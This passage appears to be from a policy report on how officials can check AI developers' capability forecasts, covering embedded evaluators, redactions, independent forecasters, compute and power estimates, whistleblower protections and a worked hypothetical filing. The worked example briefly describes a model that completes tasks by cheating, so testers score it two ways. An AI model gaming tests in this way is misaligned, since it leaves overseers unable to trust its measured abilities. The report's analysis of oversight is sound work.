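Evaluators can also check a company's reasoning. In May 2026, METR judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the argument overlooked a substantial acceleration of research before full automation.

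In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to host embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic first chose Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay for the work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

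In October, Anthropic gave six METR researchers company laptops, office space and the same internal tools as its own risk teams. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) explains that staff can talk to the researchers as they would to colleagues, except about customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's publications, though it can demand redactions in narrow, predefined categories. METR can say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified. METR relies on donations and takes no payment for this work, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, but companies give it free use of their models.

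The exception for architecture matters for forecasting because a new design can greatly reduce the compute a model needs. METR might see the effect in test scores without learning the cause, which would make it hard to judge whether the improvement will continue.

OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Their first assessments are about alignment (whether models act as their developers intend) and safeguards, so none directly checks a capability forecast. METR will examine saved versions of a model from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and might notice unexpectedly fast progress. Apollo's team of six will stay for four months, and Transluce's engagement lasts six weeks. Thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, objects that this access falls well short of what Sam Altman promised, because the evaluators can't use Slack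 and can speak only to certain staff. An official therefore shouldn't count on the evaluators to find a more candid forecast in OpenAI's planning documents.

OpenAI has published data on its models' perplexity over time. Perplexity is calculated from loss, so outsiders can use it to check whether the models are improving as a scaling law would predict.

The companies and evaluators have also discussed stricter working conditions, according to sources in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. One proposal would stop evaluators at one developer from working at another at the same time. This would protect trade secrets, but no evaluator could compare two companies' current plans, so officials would have to. Another would have company employees watch the evaluators work, which could make staff less willing to admit doubts about a forecast.

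Companies may be especially secretive about the information that forecasters need. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined the risk of AI agents misbehaving inside four developers. According to the report, those companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where it noted otherwise. By contrast, Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence from METR's later assessment of Anthropic's pace of progress.

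### Asking independent forecasters

Officials can ask outside forecasters the same questions the developer answered, without any access to the company. If the outsiders' answers differ widely from the developer's, officials should ask the developer what it knows that the outsiders don't.

When a developer's forecast differs from an outside one, an official can work out how strong the developer's private evidence would have to be to explain the gap. For example, Anthropic forecast powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research gave this about a 6% chance and pointed out that some of Anthropic's statements implied a probability above 50%, while others sounded more like 25%. If both sides had used the same public evidence in the same way, getting from 6% (odds of about 1 to 16) to 50% (even odds) would have taken private evidence about 16 times as likely to appear if powerful AI was coming by then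 as if it wasn't. For 25%, evidence about five times as likely would have been enough. An official should therefore ask first which probability the company meant, and then which unpublished results were strong enough to justify it.

A developer and outside forecasters sometimes disagree because they understood the question differently. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute, defined a threefold acceleration in AI progress before asking people about it. The study also asked about measurable signs of a transformed society, such as an unprecedented rise in global energy use.

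Outsiders can also check some claims about the past. Epoch AI found a clear acceleration on several of four measures of AI capability, which seemed to begin when developers released reasoning models in 2024. It cautioned that progress might not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to verify.

Close agreement between a developer's forecast and outside forecasts is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because both may have extrapolated the same benchmark and expert panels have also made large errors.

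### Measuring chips and power

Training a large model takes a lot of electricity, so officials can check whether a planned run is physically possible. Suppose each chip, with its share of the cooling and networking, draws two kilowatts and performs 10^15 useful operations per second. A 100-megawatt data centre could power 50,000 such chips, which would complete a run of 5 × 10^26 operations in about 116 days. A 20-megawatt site would need about 19 months. If a developer had only the smaller site but forecast that it would finish the run in four months, an official should ask where it would get the rest of the computing power.

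Officials can estimate a data center's size from satellite images and planning applications. They need electricity records, chip orders or cloud contracts for better figures, and usually have to ask the companies for these or use legal powers to get them. They may still miss a developer that rents computers in another country or trains one model across several sites. They also can't tell from electricity use whether a cluster is training a model or answering customers' questions.

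A developer can also get better results from the same hardware. Faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration, as The Indian Express reports, so an official who tracked only the company's chips and power would have missed it. A model can do much more when it has more computation at the time of use, so a large rise in the share of internal computation that goes to internal models may be an early sign of stronger capabilities. Charnock and colleagues would collect this figure, among others.

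### Employees who disagree

An employee may know that a forecast omits an important test result, or that executives lowered the researchers' probability estimate. Officials can learn this from the employee without having access to the company, but the employee needs protection from retaliation.

California's SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they report concerns to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. They must reasonably believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken SB 53. An employee who reports a deliberately misleading forecast of such a danger should be protected, because SB 53 bans misleading statements. An employee who thinks an honest forecast puts the danger too far in the future would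 probably have to show a substantial danger. California's general whistleblower law also protects other employees who report suspected violations of the law to a government agency.

The EU's whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It protects workers, including contractors and former employees, if they have reasonable grounds to believe that what they report is true. A deliberately misleading answer to a formal request from the AI Office would count as a breach, but an overconfident forecast probably wouldn't. The AI Office has an anonymous reporting channel, but a researcher in San Francisco could find it hard to enforce European protection against an American employer. SB 53 does not list the AI Office among the bodies to which staff can report.

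If a forecast has misled investors, an employee can report it to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, and federal law prohibits the developer from retaliating. Such reports may become more useful as developers sell shares to the public.

Staff who talk to outside evaluators have much less certain protection. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. Officials can reduce the risk to staff by asking the company to make its forecasters available for private interviews, so that nobody has to come forward alone.

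### Assessing an invented filing

Suppose an official asks several developers about the 100 network-intrusion tasks. In January 2027, one of them gives a 40% chance that by 31 December it will have a model that can complete at least 50 of the tasks. In April it lowers the estimate to 15%. It explains that a new data centre is late, so its next training run, of 5 × 10^26 operations, will start in September instead of May.

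The official first checks whether the delay would justify the change. Training and preparing the model takes about five months, so a run that starts in May would produce a model in October, and one that starts in September would miss the deadline. With a September start, the developer could pass the threshold only by improving its current model, for example with a better scaffold. A 15% forecast is reasonable if the delay is genuine.

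Three rivals forecast 45%, 50% and 55% for their own models, each slightly higher than in January. The problem therefore seems specific to this company. A late data centre could explain it, or the company may want to put off the safeguards required at its next risk tier.

The official can't tell an outside panel about the confidential delay, so the official asks the panel to make forecasts for all four companies under several possible start dates. For this developer, the panel's median forecast is 55% if the run starts in May and 10% if it starts in September. The September figure is close to the developer's 15%, so the start date matters more than any disagreement about the model.

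A government institute then tests the developer's newest model. The model completes 30 tasks if the testers count cheating as failure and 38 if they count it as success. Each new model from this developer has completed about 20 more tasks than the last, with a standard deviation of ten. A model from a May run would therefore complete about 50 or 58 tasks, which gives it roughly a 50% or 79% chance of passing. The official also considers the panel's 55% and settles on 60% for a run starting in May.

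Electricity records show that the supposedly late data centre has drawn about 100 megawatts since March, enough to complete the run in under four months. The company might be using the power to serve customers, or part of the cluster might not work. The official considers the delay equally likely to be genuine or not, and calculates

0.5 × 15% + 0.5 × 60% = 37.5%

The official should therefore put the chance at about 38%, two and a half times the figure in the filing. This estimate is rough because it depends heavily on the official's judgement about the delay.

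The official doesn't have to resolve this before preparing national defences. In the payment-system example, preparing made sense at any probability above 10%, and one rival gives its own model a 55% chance. The doubt matters more for the developer's safeguards. If protection against theft takes six months to install and the model could be ready in October, the work has to start by April. The official should press the developer to start now unless it can show that the delay is real.

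The best evidence would be a document written for another purpose, such as a training schedule for the company's board or a contract with chip delivery dates. If a schedule from February already lists a September start, the official might become 95% sure that the delay is genuine, and the overall estimate would fall to about 17%. If a current schedule still lists a May start, the estimate would rise to about 60%, and the official should investigate whether the company gave misleading information.

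The official should also ask what probability the researchers gave before executives approved the filing, and interview some of them separately. The institute should repeat its test after closing the loopholes that let the model cheat. At the end of the year, the official can calculate Brier scores for the developer's 15% estimate and the official's own.

### The staff this takes

The official in the example needs help from a specialist in AI evaluations, a statistician, someone who understands data centres and a lawyer. If these four people each spent three weeks on every filing, reviewing two filings a year from five developers would take 120 working weeks, or nearly three full-time staff. If each of the four risks for which the EU's Code requires tiers needed as much work, the total would be about 11 full-time staff, not counting the people who build and run the tests.

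Work inside a company takes longer. After 11 weeks at Anthropic, METR wrote a report of about 100 pages, according to thezvi. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, argues that six people cannot audit a leading AI developer. Anthropic compared its arrangement to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, but Krell replied that banks get whole teams and rotating staff. Officials could make better use of a small team by having it check one forecast thoroughly instead of reviewing everything the company does.

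Governments may struggle to pay for this expertise. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. That is roughly seven times CAISI's annual funding, though donors may pay the money over several years. Governments can get some of this expertise from METR, which already gives the AI Office technical assistance and works with the UK's AI Security Institute. But METR sees a company's plans only with that company's permission, and it may not be free to share what it learns.

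Officials also need help from people who have trained large models, many of whom have worked for a developer. Collin Burns lost his job as CAISI director over his ties to Anthropic, even though he had already given up his shares in the company. A government that excludes such people will find it hard to assess a technical forecast. If it hires them, it should keep them away from their former employers' filings.
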